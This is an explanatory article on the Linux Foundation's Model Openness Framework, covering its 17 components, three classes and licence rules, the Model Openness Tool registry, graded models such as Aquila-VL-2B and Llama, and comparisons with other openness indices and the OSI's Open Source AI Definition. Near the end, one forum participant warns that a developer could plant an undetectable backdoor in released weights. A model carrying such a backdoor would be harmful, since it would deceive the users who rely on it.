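# The Model Openness Framework: how the Linux Foundation grades the openness of AI model releases

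## What the framework requires and how a release gets its class

The Model Openness Framework (MOF) is a scheme for grading the openness of AI model releases. It lists 17 components that a developer can publish, including the trained model, its training code and its training data. A release falls into one of three classes depending on which components are public and under what licences. The Generative AI Commons, an open-membership group within the Linux Foundation's LF AI & Data, maintains the framework. It is meant to counter the common industry practice of calling a model "open source" when most of what went into it stays private or its licence forbids certain uses.

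### What "open source" models leave out

Training a large AI model sets its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model behaves. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machine and train it further for a new purpose. They also need the datasets and the training code, which few developers release, to see what data the developer used or to repeat the training and check the developer's account of it.

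Whether people may legally do any of this depends on the licence, which sets the terms of use. In software, "open source" has a fairly exact meaning. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, maintains a definition and approves licences that meet it, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let anyone use, study, modify and share the code for any purpose. AI developers have used the term more loosely. Meta's Llama models have restrictive licence conditions and come with code for running them but not for training them, so they do not typically count as open source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). According to the same report, "open-weight" is a more accurate term for most publicly released models, because the public can download the weights but not the training code or datasets.

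In 2022, over 79% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, went to models whose developers had disclosed their training data. By 2025 the share had fallen to 39%, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

Critics call the misuse of the label open-washing. Scholars cited in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) warn that developers do it to influence policymakers, regulators and consumers. In *The Model Openness Framework*, the paper that introduced the MOF, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) complain that some developers call their models "open source" despite attaching restrictions, such as a ban on training other models with the model's outputs. They also complain that most developers hold back nearly everything except the architecture and the final weights. White and colleagues do not attribute all of this to marketing. They think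 many developers have not realised that open-source licences suit conventional software and fit models badly. Other developers don't choose a licence at all. White and colleagues cite a count in which 64.67% of the models on Hugging Face had none.

Even where a licence exists, its terms may be lost when others reuse the material. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced models into the applications built with them. In 35.5% of these moves, the application's developers dropped restrictive clauses by relicensing the material under permissive terms. Jewitt (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, audited 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application, looking for releases that carry a permissive label but lack the licence text and copyright notice that the licence requires. The paper advises practitioners to trust the licence files and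 notices rather than the label.

### Who wrote the rules

Matt White and Ibrahim Haddad of the Linux Foundation, Cailean Osborne of the University of Oxford and three coauthors published the first version of their paper in March 2024 and the sixth by October. The current rules date from 17 December 2024, when the Generative AI Commons issued version 1.0 of LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), a document of about fifteen pages edited by Arnaud Le Hors of IBM. Like internet standards, it uses MUST for requirements, SHOULD for recommendations and MAY for permissions. Some of the disputes discussed below are about which of these words applies.

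The list of components grew from 16 to 17. *The MOF in a Nutshell*, LF AI & Data's introduction for newcomers, lists 16, as does the sample configuration file that White and colleagues print, which has a single entry for the model's parameters. The specification lists 17 because it separates the final parameters from the intermediate ones, the snapshots that developers save during training. *MOT*, a slide presentation from May 2026 (Le Hors, 2026), also lists 17, but it shows the parameters once and counts the configuration file, which the specification treats as an extra.

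### Openness and completeness

White and colleagues think "open" has too many meanings, so the MOF uses two words instead. A developer who calls a model "open" may mean that its licence is permissive, that anyone can download it, that it comes with datasets, or that its documentation is thorough, and the person downloading it can't tell which.

*Openness* concerns only the licence and applies to one component at a time. A component is open if its licence lets anyone use, study, modify and redistribute it for any purpose. Otherwise it is not open. The research collaboration BigScience made the weights, data and code of its language model BLOOM available, but under a licence that rules out some uses, so White and colleagues do not call it open. They do accept GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, which came out under Apache 2.0.

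In the paper, *completeness* refers only to availability, meaning how many of the components the developer releases. Osborne (2025), in *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D*, also wants each item to be "thorough, self-contained, and meaningfully usable", but little in the grading tests for that. For example, the specification only recommends (SHOULD) what a model card ought to contain, so a thin card counts the same as a good one.

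The classes combine the two ideas. They rank releases by completeness, and in general only open components count.

### The 17 components

Each class includes everything in the class below it. At FOSDEM (2025), a conference for open-source developers, Le Hors matched the classes to what people want to do with a model. Class III, Open Model, is for people who want to use a model, adapt it and build products on it. Class II, Open Tooling, adds enough to study how the training worked and check the developer's benchmark claims. Class I, Open Science, is for people who want to reproduce the model. Le Hors spoke of reproducing "the same exact model", although the specification guarantees only a similar one.

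| Class | Component | Kind | Accepted licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Model architecture | Code | OSI-approved |
| III | Final model parameters | Data | CDLA-Permissive-2.0 preferred; other open data licences or OSI-approved |
| III | Technical report (or research paper) | Document | CC-BY-4.0 preferred; other open content licences |
| III | Evaluation results | Document | CC-BY-4.0 preferred; other open content licences |
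| III | Model card | Document | CC-BY-4.0 preferred; other open content licences |
| III | Data card | Document | CC-BY-4.0 preferred; other open content licences |
| III | Sample model outputs (optional) | Data or code | No licence |
| II | Training, validation and testing code | Code | OSI-approved |
| II | Inference code | Code | OSI-approved |
| II | Evaluation code | Code | OSI-approved |
| II | Evaluation data | Data | CDLA-Permissive-2.0 preferred; CC-BY-4.0 or other open data licences |
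| II | Supporting libraries and tools (optional in most versions of the rules) | Code | OSI-approved |
| I | Research paper | Document | CC-BY-4.0 preferred; other open content licences |
| I | Datasets | Data | CDLA-Permissive-2.0 or CC-BY-4.0 preferred; any licence or none |
| I | Data preprocessing code | Code | OSI-approved |
| I | Intermediate model parameters | Data | CDLA-Permissive-2.0 preferred; other open data licences or OSI-approved |
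| I | Model metadata (optional) | Data | CDLA-Permissive-2.0 preferred; CC-BY-4.0 or other open data licences |

CDLA-Permissive-2.0 is a Linux Foundation licence for data. CC-BY-4.0, from Creative Commons, lets people reuse a text as long as they credit its author.

The architecture component is the code that defines the network's design, such as how many layers it has and how they connect. Inference code runs the finished model. A model card describes the model's intended uses, performance and risks; Caldeira (2025), in *Building Trust in GenAI*, compares it to a nutrition label. A data card describes the training data, with summary statistics and an account of how the developer collected it. The card does not contain the data itself, so a developer can keep every training example secret in a Class III release.

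The specification also allows evaluation results to be included in the technical report, the research paper or the model card. Developers who tested the model on widely available benchmarks can name the benchmarks and their versions instead of releasing them. If the raw datasets are already online, developers can link to them, provided they also release the preprocessing code.

### Why weights count as data

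When White and colleagues wrote their paper, developers commonly released weights under Apache 2.0 or MIT. White and colleagues argue that this wrongly treats weights as software. A software licence covers the architecture, which people write as code, but in their view it does not cover weights, which are numbers produced by training.

The practical worry is that most permissive software licences do not mention data or address the right to modify and redistribute parameters. White and colleagues imagine a developer who waits until a model is widely used and then demands royalties, leaving its users with an unexpected legal obligation. They add that data licences deal better with privacy and data rights. They also want the architecture and the weights in separate files, so that each can have its own licence.

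It is hard to judge how strong the argument is. The paper calls the question an untested grey area, and the royalty story is hypothetical. Osborne's slides state that model weights "cannot be copyrighted or patented". If that is right, neither a software licence nor a data licence can grant copyright permissions for weights, because there is no copyright to license. Osborne now recommends OpenMDW, a newer Linux Foundation licence for whole model releases. The question has little effect on the grade, because the specification prefers a data licence for weights but accepts any OSI-approved licence. A model with Apache-licensed weights can therefore still qualify.

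### From inventory to self-declared class

White and colleagues set out seven steps, and the developer carries out nearly all of them. It first lists everything it made or used in producing the model, with each item's location, version and licence. It then matches the items to the MOF's components. Several items may fall under one component, as when the training code is spread over a dozen files.

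The third step is to check the licences. The Model Openness Tool (MOT), a public website that applies the MOF, does this for each component. According to its documentation, LF AI & Data's *Model Openness Tool*, it looks first for a licence on the component itself, then for one that covers all components of that kind (all the code, say), and then for one that covers the whole release. If it finds none, the component is not open. An open licence of the wrong kind for the component, such as Apache 2.0 on a model card, passes with a warning.

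A release gets the highest class for which every required component is present and open. Except for datasets, a component under a restrictive licence counts as absent. A release that lacks a required component drops to a lower class if it meets that class's requirements, and otherwise gets no class.

The developer then writes a machine-readable configuration file, called MOF.JSON in the paper, which lists what the release contains, where each component is and which licence covers it. The release must also include the licence texts, in one LICENSE file or several. This requirement addresses the problem Jewitt found of releases that carry a licence label but don't include the licence text.

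In the sixth step the developer declares the release's class itself, with no central authority grading it, and in the seventh it gets a badge to display on the project's page. Other people can file a dispute if they think a claim is false. Otherwise, White and colleagues rely on the developer's honesty and concern for its reputation, even though the framework exists because developers mislabel their models.

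### A worked example

Suppose a university laboratory publishes a language model under the invented name Heron. It releases the architecture code under Apache 2.0, the final weights under CDLA-Permissive-2.0, and a technical report with benchmark results, a model card and a data card under CC-BY-4.0. It doesn't release sample outputs, which are optional. The laboratory can declare Class III because Heron has all six required components under open licences.

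A year later, the laboratory releases its training, inference and evaluation code under the MIT licence, and the test questions it wrote for the model under CDLA-Permissive-2.0. Heron now has all ten components required for Class II, so it moves up to that class.

Now take away the data card. Nine of the ten components are still there, all with open licences, and Heron has no class at all. Class II includes everything in Class III, and Class III requires a data card. The result is the same if the laboratory keeps the card online but forbids commercial use of it. Nor would it help to publish the training data, the preprocessing code, the intermediate weights and a full research paper. Heron would then have 13 of the 14 components that Class I requires and would still be unclassified, while last year's version, with six, keeps its Class III. (The repair is cheap. The specification allows the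 data card to be part of the model card, so a few paragraphs there about the training data would restore the grade.)

An index with a point for each component would reverse the ranking of these releases. White and colleagues chose classes instead, and they warn readers not to treat them as a gradient of openness. They defend the all-or-nothing approach from the history of open-source software, where a program is not open source if any essential part lacks an approved licence. Classes are also more practical, because an index would let a developer make up for restricted weights with many well-documented extras. A user could then not work out from a score of 80 whether they may use the model in a product, as they can from Class III.

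One drawback is that a short document counts for as much as the weights. White and colleagues concede that such a simple classification may miss nuances. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the online forum r/LocalLLaMA, found that the forum's members know and argue about missing data, missing code and licence terms, but judge a release mainly by what they can do with the weights. The study concludes that openness works less as a yes-or-no property than as a matter of what users can realistically do. To such users, Heron is the same model with or without its data card. The MOF partly reflects this view, since each class corresponds to a set of uses, but it gives no credit to a useful release that is missing one required document.

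### Where the rules disagree

The paper, the specification and the slides contradict one another in several places, and some of the contradictions can change a grade.

The most serious inconsistency concerns training data. Every required component generally needs an open licence, and Le Hors's slides of May 2026 still give that rule with no exception. But the specification and the main text of the paper accept Class I datasets under any licence or none. White and colleagues allow this because most pre-training data is subject to copyright, so the developer is in no position to license it. Yet the paper's limitations section still states that the MOF "requires data to be open using an open license". The instructions for the configuration file also conflict with the exception, because they exclude any component without an open licence. A Class I release's unlicensed data would therefore be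 missing from the file that documents the release's class.

The exception appears in the specification's entry for datasets and again in its licence table, so it is presumably the rule to apply. Under it, a release can reach the top class, Open Science, even though its training data is not open by the MOF's own definition. Researchers may inspect such data but have no clear permission to reuse it.

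The sources also disagree, to a lesser extent, about whether supporting libraries and tools are required. The paper, the slides of Le Hors (2025) and the 2026 slides list them as optional. The specification's table of classes marks sample outputs and metadata as optional, but not the libraries. Its detailed entry recommends publishing the libraries and requires it for any that the developer created, a condition the paper also mentions. If Heron's laboratory wrote its own data loader, keeping it private would rule out Class II under the specification but not under the slides.

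The specification uses SHOULD for the configuration file in its overview of the components, but MUST in the file's own entry. The MUST is probably an oversight, because an appendix lists the change from MUST to SHOULD as a deliberate departure from the paper.

The specification is inconsistent about whether an open licence has to suit the type of component it covers. At the start, this is a MUST, but in the entries for model cards and other documents, the licence MUST be open and only SHOULD suit the type. Le Hors's slides also give the looser rule, and the tool applies it. Le Hors told the FOSDEM audience that releases often have just one licence, which properly fits only one kind of component. Under the stricter rule, a model released entirely under Apache 2.0, including its model card, would get no class, but the tool accepts it with a warning.

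## Grading real models: Aquila-VL-2B and the public registry

To grade a model under these rules, someone fills in a web form on the Model Openness Tool (MOT), which LF AI & Data launched in beta at a conference in Paris. The MOT also keeps a public registry of the results.

According to the tool's documentation from LF AI & Data, the user identifies the model, marks which components are public and enters their licences. The user needs to enter very little to get a first result, and can then add details and try again.

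Some components count as included even when they have no separate file. If the model card describes the training data, the user has to record the data card as included, and the same applies to benchmark results that appear inside a technical report. A user who misses this instruction can deny a release a class it qualifies for.

The tool shows the class and saves the answers as a YAML file, a plain-text format for structured data. The user then submits the file to the tool's GitHub repository as a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers can accept or reject. Anyone can propose a new entry or a correction to an old one, so people outside Meta can submit its models. Each registered model has a page listing its components and their licences, and models that qualify get a badge linking to that page.

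There seems to be no published count of the registered models or of how many reach each class. As of May 2026, neither the documentation nor the tool's landing page, LF AI & Data's *Model Openness Framework (MOF)*, gave one. (The address of Aquila-VL-2B's page ends in 1130, but that is an identifier and need not mean that the registry holds over a thousand models.)

### The first Class I model

Aquila-VL-2B is a small model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) that answers questions about images in English and Chinese. LF AI & Data announced it as the first model to reach Class I, Open Science. BAAI produced the qualifying version after its first submission failed. Neither the announcement nor the model card explains why it failed.

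According to the card, BAAI (2024) published the model, its main dataset and a technical report on 25 October 2024, and added the intermediate checkpoints on 19 November. Class I requires these checkpoints, so the October release could not have qualified under any licence. BAAI put them in a separate repository, with a table comparing the results of four earlier stages with those of the final model. The missing checkpoints may well be why the first submission failed, but the dates alone don't prove it.

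There is less evidence about the licence. The card lists Apache 2.0 for the model, and nothing in it suggests an earlier, different licence. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *AquilaChat* page, BAAI used its own licence agreement for a previous model, AquilaChat2-70B.

The grade also covers less than the name "Open Science" suggests. BAAI built Aquila-VL-2B from two finished models, Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Google's image encoder SigLIP, and trained the result on about 40 million pairs of images and text. The three datasets on the card are BAAI's own, and Alibaba has not published the text it used to train Qwen2.5. A researcher can therefore repeat BAAI's part of the work, starting from Qwen's finished weights, but can't examine Alibaba's training text.

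White and colleagues define the datasets component as the data for any form of training, including pre-training. On a strict reading, Aquila-VL-2B would lack a required component. But people who apply the MOF don't always read it that way. Peng, Qian and colleagues graded 22 models for *MultiFinBen* (2025), a test of how well AI models handle financial tasks, and for one model built on another organisation's they assessed only the fine-tuned portion. The MOF's configuration file does have a field for the original model, so users can at least find out that a model was built on another.

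### Llama gets no class

Meta's Llama models are among the best-known open-weight models, but none of the versions that Peng and colleagues list qualifies for a class. They put both Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Scout at 0% of Class III, which means that neither has any of the six required components. A score of 17% corresponds to one component and 67% to four.

Llama falls short of Class III because of its licence. Meta publishes the weights, but Osborne lists the Llama Community License Agreement among the restrictive licences, so they don't count. They would count if Meta released them under Apache 2.0. The missing training code makes no difference here, because Class III doesn't require it.

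GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI keeps private, scores 17% in the same table, which puts it one component ahead of a model that anyone can run at home. Neither model has a class, so the difference doesn't affect their grades. But percentages like these form a rough index, which White and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Of the 22 models, only LLaVA-1.6, which reads images as well as text, qualifies for any class. It reaches Class III and is 80% of the way to Class II. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni are 67% of the way to Class III. The sample is small, and the researchers chose it for a finance benchmark, so it can't replace the missing registry count. But the results suggest that even the lowest class is hard to reach.

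### Who checks the entries

Since developers declare their own class, White and colleagues rely on other people to spot false claims and notify the organisation that hosts the project. LF AI & Data could give a different impression in its announcement about Aquila-VL-2B, where it writes that the model "earned" its rating and, in the caption under a screenshot of the registry page, calls the rating a "Class I Certification".

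The public files make it possible to check a model's entry. An entry can give the location of each component and its licence, and a pull request records who proposed what. Someone is fairly likely to check the entry for a famous model, but much less likely to check one for an obscure model, and Osborne puts the number of models uploaded to Hugging Face at around 5,000 a day.

Le Hors reported only failed attempts to fill in entries automatically when he presented the tool in May 2026, though software could in principle do some of this work. It is hard to automate because the licence label on a model's page may be wrong or lack the licence text behind it, as Jewitt found, and because a program would also have to recognise that three paragraphs in a model card amount to a data card.

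Honest people also get the grades wrong. Peng and colleagues write that the open-source models "mostly fall under Class III", but their table shows only one model that qualifies. An appendix lists LLaVA-1.6 as Class II, a grade the table shows as unfinished. One of Peng's coauthors, Xiao-Yang Liu, also coauthored the MOF paper. The wording of the labels probably contributed to the errors. The table labels Llama "Class III - Open Model - In progress (0%)", which is easy to mistake for a grade.

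Osborne, one of the framework's authors, gives his own reasons why it is hard to apply. Developers have to find a suitable licence for each component, keep track of licence files in different parts of the repository, and submit the model to the MOT to get the configuration file. He adds that most users don't understand what the licences imply, and that with so many licences, a change to one could go unnoticed. These criticisms helped to motivate OpenMDW, the single licence for a whole release.

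The European Open Source AI Index does not depend on developers to assess their own models. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) launched it in February 2025 as the successor to Opening Up ChatGPT, an index they had started in 2023. For each feature of a model, the index gives a rating (open, partial or closed), a link to the evidence and a note explaining the rating.

A provider's claim to be open is one of the reasons the European Open Source AI Index includes a model, so open-washing attracts scrutiny. When Proton advertised its assistant Lumo as fully open source, the index's team examined it and found it the least open of all the "open" assistants they had added. Developers of such products have little reason to enter them in the MOT, and although other people can, nobody is responsible for doing so.

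### Classes and scores

A model can score well for openness and still get no class under the MOF. BigScience made BLOOMZ by training BLOOM further to follow instructions and kept BLOOM's restrictive licence, so BLOOMZ, like Llama, gets no class. The European Open Source AI Index (2025) reported that BLOOMZ held second place in its ranking until May 2025, when YuLan-Mini, a Chinese model, overtook it.

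Dingemanse (2024) uses BLOOMZ and Llama 3.1 as examples in a guide to the dimensions of openness, because their developers called both "open source" and they differ so much. Neither model has an MOF class, so a researcher who wants to study training data can't learn about BLOOMZ's advantage over Llama from the grade. The index, in contrast, can mislead a company that wants to build a product, because the licence is one item among many and a model can rank high even if its licence bans the company's intended use.

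Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores openness by adding up points. Its *Openness Index Specification V1.0* lists six components worth up to three points each: access to the weights, their licence, access to the training data, the data's licence, disclosure of the training method, and the training code. The company then converts the total of up to 18 points to a scale from 0 to 100, according to its *Openness Index Methodology*.

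The specification's example scores give Llama 3.3 70B three points for downloadable weights, one for the licence, one for partial details about its data and two for a limited account of its methods. This gives a rough minimum of 7 points out of 18, or 39 out of 100, assuming it gets nothing for the data's licence or the training code. Llama loses two points for its licence but gains two for the account of its methods, which is the kind of trade-off that White and colleagues wanted to rule out.

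Ai2's OLMo 3 gets 16 of 18 points, or 89 out of 100. It loses two points because its data licence requires attribution. The MOF, by contrast, does not treat attribution as a restriction, and one of its preferred licences for datasets, CC-BY-4.0, requires it.

Scoring systems are better at handling models built on another developer's model. Artificial Analysis can lower a model's score when the developer of its base model disclosed little. The European index has separate entries for the data and weights of the base model and of the version that people use. Either assessment would itself show that Aquila-VL-2B is built on a language model with undisclosed training data.

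A third approach gives no overall verdict. In 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts to work out what openness means in AI. Mozilla's *Technical Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* explains that part of the difficulty is that nobody can say exactly what a model's "source code" is. It could be the weights or the training data.

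The resulting framework appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026. Like the MOF, it divides a model into components, but it treats openness as a gradient and does not set one correct level. According to Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI*, it also treats safety as dependent on the system around a model, including its safeguards and moderation. White and colleagues leave safety out of the MOF. The gradient can describe BLOOMZ more fairly than a missing class or a rank can, but it doesn't give buyers a badge to look for.

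### Reception

The MOF paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. White and colleagues wrote a new abstract for it that mentions OpenMDW. Some researchers have adopted the framework. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) uses it to show financial firms which parts of a model they may use and on what terms. Forrester, a market research company, has launched an unrelated scheme with nearly the same name, the Forrester AI Model Openness Framework.

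Other work has kept the idea of assessing components separately, but not the MOF's classes. *MusGO* (2025) assesses 16 music-generating models with a weighted score out of 100 and allows partial credit. The training procedure was at least partly disclosed for all 16 models and fully disclosed for 11, but only Stable Audio Open had fully open training data. The MOF has no partial credit, so it would miss much of this variation. OpenUK's report *AI Openness* (July 2026) lists the MOF among several schemes that assess components separately, and describes this approach as likely better than a single definition.

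The strongest endorsement comes from the United Nations University. Its report *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) recommends the MOF as the reference standard for assessing the openness of AI systems that seek recognition as digital public goods. The Digital Public Goods Alliance certifies these goods, which are open technologies that serve the UN's development goals. No AI system had received that recognition when the report came out in July 2026.

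A more basic criticism of both the European index and the MOF is that a release can have the right licence and other properties and still leave people unable to modify the model. *When Openness Fails* (2025) distinguishes these properties from what people can do with a release and from the effects that openness is supposed to have, such as autonomy. MOF grades are based only on files and licences, on the assumption that the uses listed for each class will follow.

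In a foreword to the UN University report, its rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, points out that an AI system under an open-source licence may remain out of reach for most people because others control the data, computing power and expertise needed to run it. Stinckwich and colleagues therefore support the MOF but also propose access to public-interest computing and to training data in local languages.

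## The Open Source AI Definition: a shared list of components and a different threshold

Early in 2024, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) took a pre-release version of the MOF's component list as the starting point for its own Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). Unlike the MOF, the OSAID has no classes, so a system either meets it or doesn't.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) definition of open source software requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. For a model, it is unclear what that form is, because developers can either train the finished weights further or change the data and train again from scratch. The OSI began discussing the problem with outside experts in 2022, and by its own account the talks stalled over data. It hired a consultant, Mer Joyce, who asked volunteers to go through the MOF's list of components item by item.

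### The vote

Four groups, with 32 members in total, each examined one system. One group studied Pythia, a research model from EleutherAI with a permissive licence. Two others studied BLOOM and Meta's Llama 2, which both had restrictive licences, although BLOOM's developers had released much more detail. The fourth studied OpenCV, a computer vision library that the OSI included to cover machine learning outside generative AI. Some participants asked why the OSI was studying Llama 2 and BLOOM, whose licences ruled them out, when Mistral had models under Apache 2.0. The organisers replied that licences were irrelevant at this stage because the groups only had to work out which components people need.

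Members voted on whether each component was required to use, study, modify or share the system, so one person could give a component up to four votes. Joyce added up the votes from all four groups and compared each component's total with the mean total, µ. The Open Source Initiative's profile *Mer Joyce* lists the thresholds, and her *Report on working group recommendations* reports the results.

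| Votes | Result | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Over 2µ | Required | Training, validation and testing code; inference code; architecture; parameters; supporting libraries and tools |
| 1.5µ to 2µ | Likely required | Data preprocessing code |
| µ to 1.5µ | Maybe required | Training datasets; testing datasets; usage documentation; research paper |
| 0.5µ to µ | Likely not required | Model card; evaluation code; validation datasets; benchmarking datasets; other data documentation |
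| Under 0.5µ | Not required | Data card; evaluation data; evaluation results; metadata; sample outputs; technical report; benchmark inference code |

Joyce set the cutoff below "likely required", where she saw a big drop in the votes, which made training datasets optional. The voting method put datasets at a disadvantage because a member who thought them essential for studying a model, but irrelevant to running or sharing it, could give them only one vote.

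In September 2024, shortly before the release candidate, a forum member with the username samj counted the votes again and found 28 for training datasets, where the Open Source Initiative (OSI) had counted 20. The argument that followed is in the OSI's discussion thread *We heard you*. Only the Llama 2 group had been able to vote -1, and its minus votes had cancelled other groups' votes. Two of its eight members worked for Meta, which made some participants suspicious. But by samj's count, the most minus votes, 49, came from Stefano Zacchiroli of the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, who wanted training data to be mandatory and did not know that his votes were working against that.

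The OSI apologised later in the thread and agreed that every -1 should count as 0. It has since reported that the recount gave the same results, which appears to be right for training datasets. The mean of samj's totals is about 19.6, so their 28 votes are 1.4 times the mean, which is still "maybe required". But two more votes would have put the datasets above Joyce's line, and samj pointed out that treating training and testing data as one item would have added four votes.

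Zacchiroli thought the vote showed an even split and no consensus. In the recount, 15 people, close to half the members, had voted that training data was required to study a system. The OSI agreed that there was no consensus and said the vote had only produced a hypothesis to test.

### The trial reviews

The OSI hypothesized that a definition could leave training data optional and still exclude models such as Llama, Grok and Phi. It also wanted the definition to admit Pythia, whose dataset faces a legal challenge in the United States. Volunteers reviewed 13 systems against drafts of the definition, mostly in May 2024.

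| Outcome | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI); OLMo (Ai2); Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360); T5 (Google) |
| Would pass under a different licence | BLOOM (BigScience); StarCoder2 (BigCode); Falcon (Technology Innovation Institute) |
| Failed | Llama 2 (Meta); Grok (xAI); Phi-2 (Microsoft); Mixtral (Mistral) |

The table doesn't quite match the list of 13. StarCoder2 has a result but isn't on the list, while Arctic, OpenCV and Viking are on the list but have no result.

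These outcomes fit the hypothesis, but the reviews behind them were thin. Most reviewers could not finish because they couldn't find the documents they needed. Joyce's *Initial Report on Definition Validation* reports their complaints that no single place shows a model's components with their licences, and that the code may be in several repositories. Amanda Casari and Abdoulaye Diack of Google, who reviewed OLMo, did not feel equipped to judge the terms on anything other than software. LLM360 certified its own models. Mixtral failed because its data preprocessing code had no OSI-approved licence, which the organisers learned from the Opening Up ChatGPT index.

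One forum member asked whether the reviews checked that a skilled person could recreate a system. Reviewers only looked for the listed components, which the organisers assumed would be enough.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) concluded that it should keep certifying licences, as it does for software, and not try to certify AI systems. It thinks developers are best placed to list their components and the terms for each. The OSI also says in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that the trial results "are not certifications of any kind". Developers can publish their list of components in the MOF's registry.

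### What version 1.0 requires

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. Under the definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share an open source AI system for any purpose, which requires access to its code, its parameters and what the OSI calls "data information".

Data information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the training data, including any it can't share, and explain where the data came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. It must also list the data that is available publicly or from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get it.

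The definition requires all code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, to be released under OSI-approved licences. Parameters must be released under OSI-approved "terms". The OSI chose that word because it is not yet clear whether a licence is the right legal instrument for parameters.

A checklist from the Open Source Initiative (OSI) maps these requirements to the MOF's components. The OSI warns that the checklist "is not an operating manual to evaluate Open Source AI". It suits generative AI better than other kinds, and if a developer withholds the datasets, a reviewer has to judge whether the remaining documents describe them well enough. The two standards compare as follows.

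| Component | Needed for MOF class | OSI |
|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | III | Required |
| Final model parameters | III | Required |
| Technical report | III | Can supply data information |
| Evaluation results | III | Optional |
| Model card | III | Optional |
| Data card | III | Can supply data information |
| Sample model outputs | Optional | Optional |
| Training, validation and testing code | II | Required |
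| Inference code | II | Required |
| Evaluation code | II | Optional |
| Evaluation data | II | Optional |
| Supporting libraries and tools | Optional in most versions of the rules | Required |
| Research paper | I | Can supply data information |
| Datasets | I | Should satisfy the data requirement if released |
| Data preprocessing code | I | Required |
| Intermediate model parameters | I | Not on the checklist; the definition gives them as an example |
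| Model metadata | Optional | Optional |

The OSI's requirements don't match any single point on the MOF's scale of classes, although the OSI suggests thinking of them as a bar laid across it. Heron, the invented model from the worked example, reaches Class II without its data preprocessing code, but that omission alone means it fails the OSI's definition. If the laboratory published that code, its supporting libraries and a full description of the training data, but took down the model card and the evaluation results, Heron could then meet the OSI's definition but would have no MOF class.

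Class I comes closest to guaranteeing that a model meets the OSAID, since it includes the preprocessing code and the datasets, though not always the libraries. Models built on other models are a harder case. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) interprets the OSAID as covering base models as well as trained ones. If so, Aquila-VL-2B, the first model in Class I, would probably fail. BAAI would have to supply the training code for its base model, Qwen2.5, and a complete description of that model's data, which are Alibaba's to release.

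### LF AI & Data's own definitions

While the OSI was still drafting its definition, LF AI & Data published two of its own. Ibrahim Haddad, its general manager, presented them as an extension of the MOF with a narrower scope than the OSI's work.

Haddad defines an "open source AI model" as the architecture in source code, the weights and "information about the data used to train the model", under licences that allow any recipient to use, change, share or sell them without restriction. An "open science AI model" adds all the source code, training data, configuration files, research and documentation needed to reproduce a similar model.

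The definition of an open source AI model requires much less than the OSI does. It doesn't mention training code or data preprocessing code, and it sets no standard for the information about the data, so a short data card might be enough. Heron's first release, which reached Class III, would have qualified even without the model card and evaluation results that Class III requires. LF AI & Data expects the model projects in its own community to meet this definition, so a project can call its model open source by the Linux Foundation's definition even if it doesn't meet the OSI's.

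Haddad's definition of open science, however, includes licences to the training data, which the MOF's specification doesn't require for Class I.

The AI Alliance, a coalition of AI developers and users, asks for about as little as Haddad does. Its working definition of an open source model covers the weights, the architecture code and a model card, under a permissive licence. The Alliance gives Llama as an example, although Llama's licence is restrictive. It argues that a single strict definition could discourage developers from releasing their best models, and that the field has time to settle the question.

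### The dispute over training data

The OSI describes its position on training data as the most contentious outcome of the process. Critics of the position argue that nobody can properly study or modify a model without its training data. On the forum, samj compared using such a model to eating suspect food without knowing the ingredients. Another participant warned that a developer could plant a backdoor in the weights that users could not detect.

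Zacchiroli objected mainly to the name. He thought a late draft could do some good, but that anything called "open source AI" should require the data, and he hoped for separate tiers or labels. He also called the OSI's choice a political decision that it was entitled to make, and he is listed as an endorser of version 1.0. But Julia Ferraioli and other critics of the process announced that they wanted to end their OSI membership, according to heise online's *AI definition*.

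The OSI replies that training data is not the equivalent of source code, because people who modify a trained model don't necessarily go back to the data. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) also gives legal reasons. European copyright law allows developers to train on some protected material but not to redistribute it. Patients may agree to the use of their records in a medical model but not to their publication. Large datasets also tend to contain some copyrighted material by accident, and the OSI doesn't think that finding it should disqualify a model from being open source. The OSI argues that requiring all the data would limit open source AI to the few fields where developers can train on open data alone.

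Samj proposed adopting the MOF's Class I rule, which requires the datasets to be released but accepts any licence or none. This would not help a hospital that is not allowed to publish its records under any licence.

There is a strong case for exempting medical records, but the definition doesn't limit the exemption to such data. In its FAQ, the OSI sorts training data into four kinds and says that developers must share any data that others may freely copy and pass on. Version 1.0 of the definition doesn't contain this rule. It requires a description of all the data and a list of what is available elsewhere, so a developer who could lawfully publish a dataset but prefers not to can still comply.

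Another complaint, from the forum thread *Open Source to require documentation for the first time for AI?*, is that someone has to interpret phrases such as "sufficiently detailed information" and "skilled person". The OSI reviews a licence once and developers then use it many times, but someone has to apply the OSAID separately to each system. The complaint is hard to answer because the OSI has declined to do this itself.

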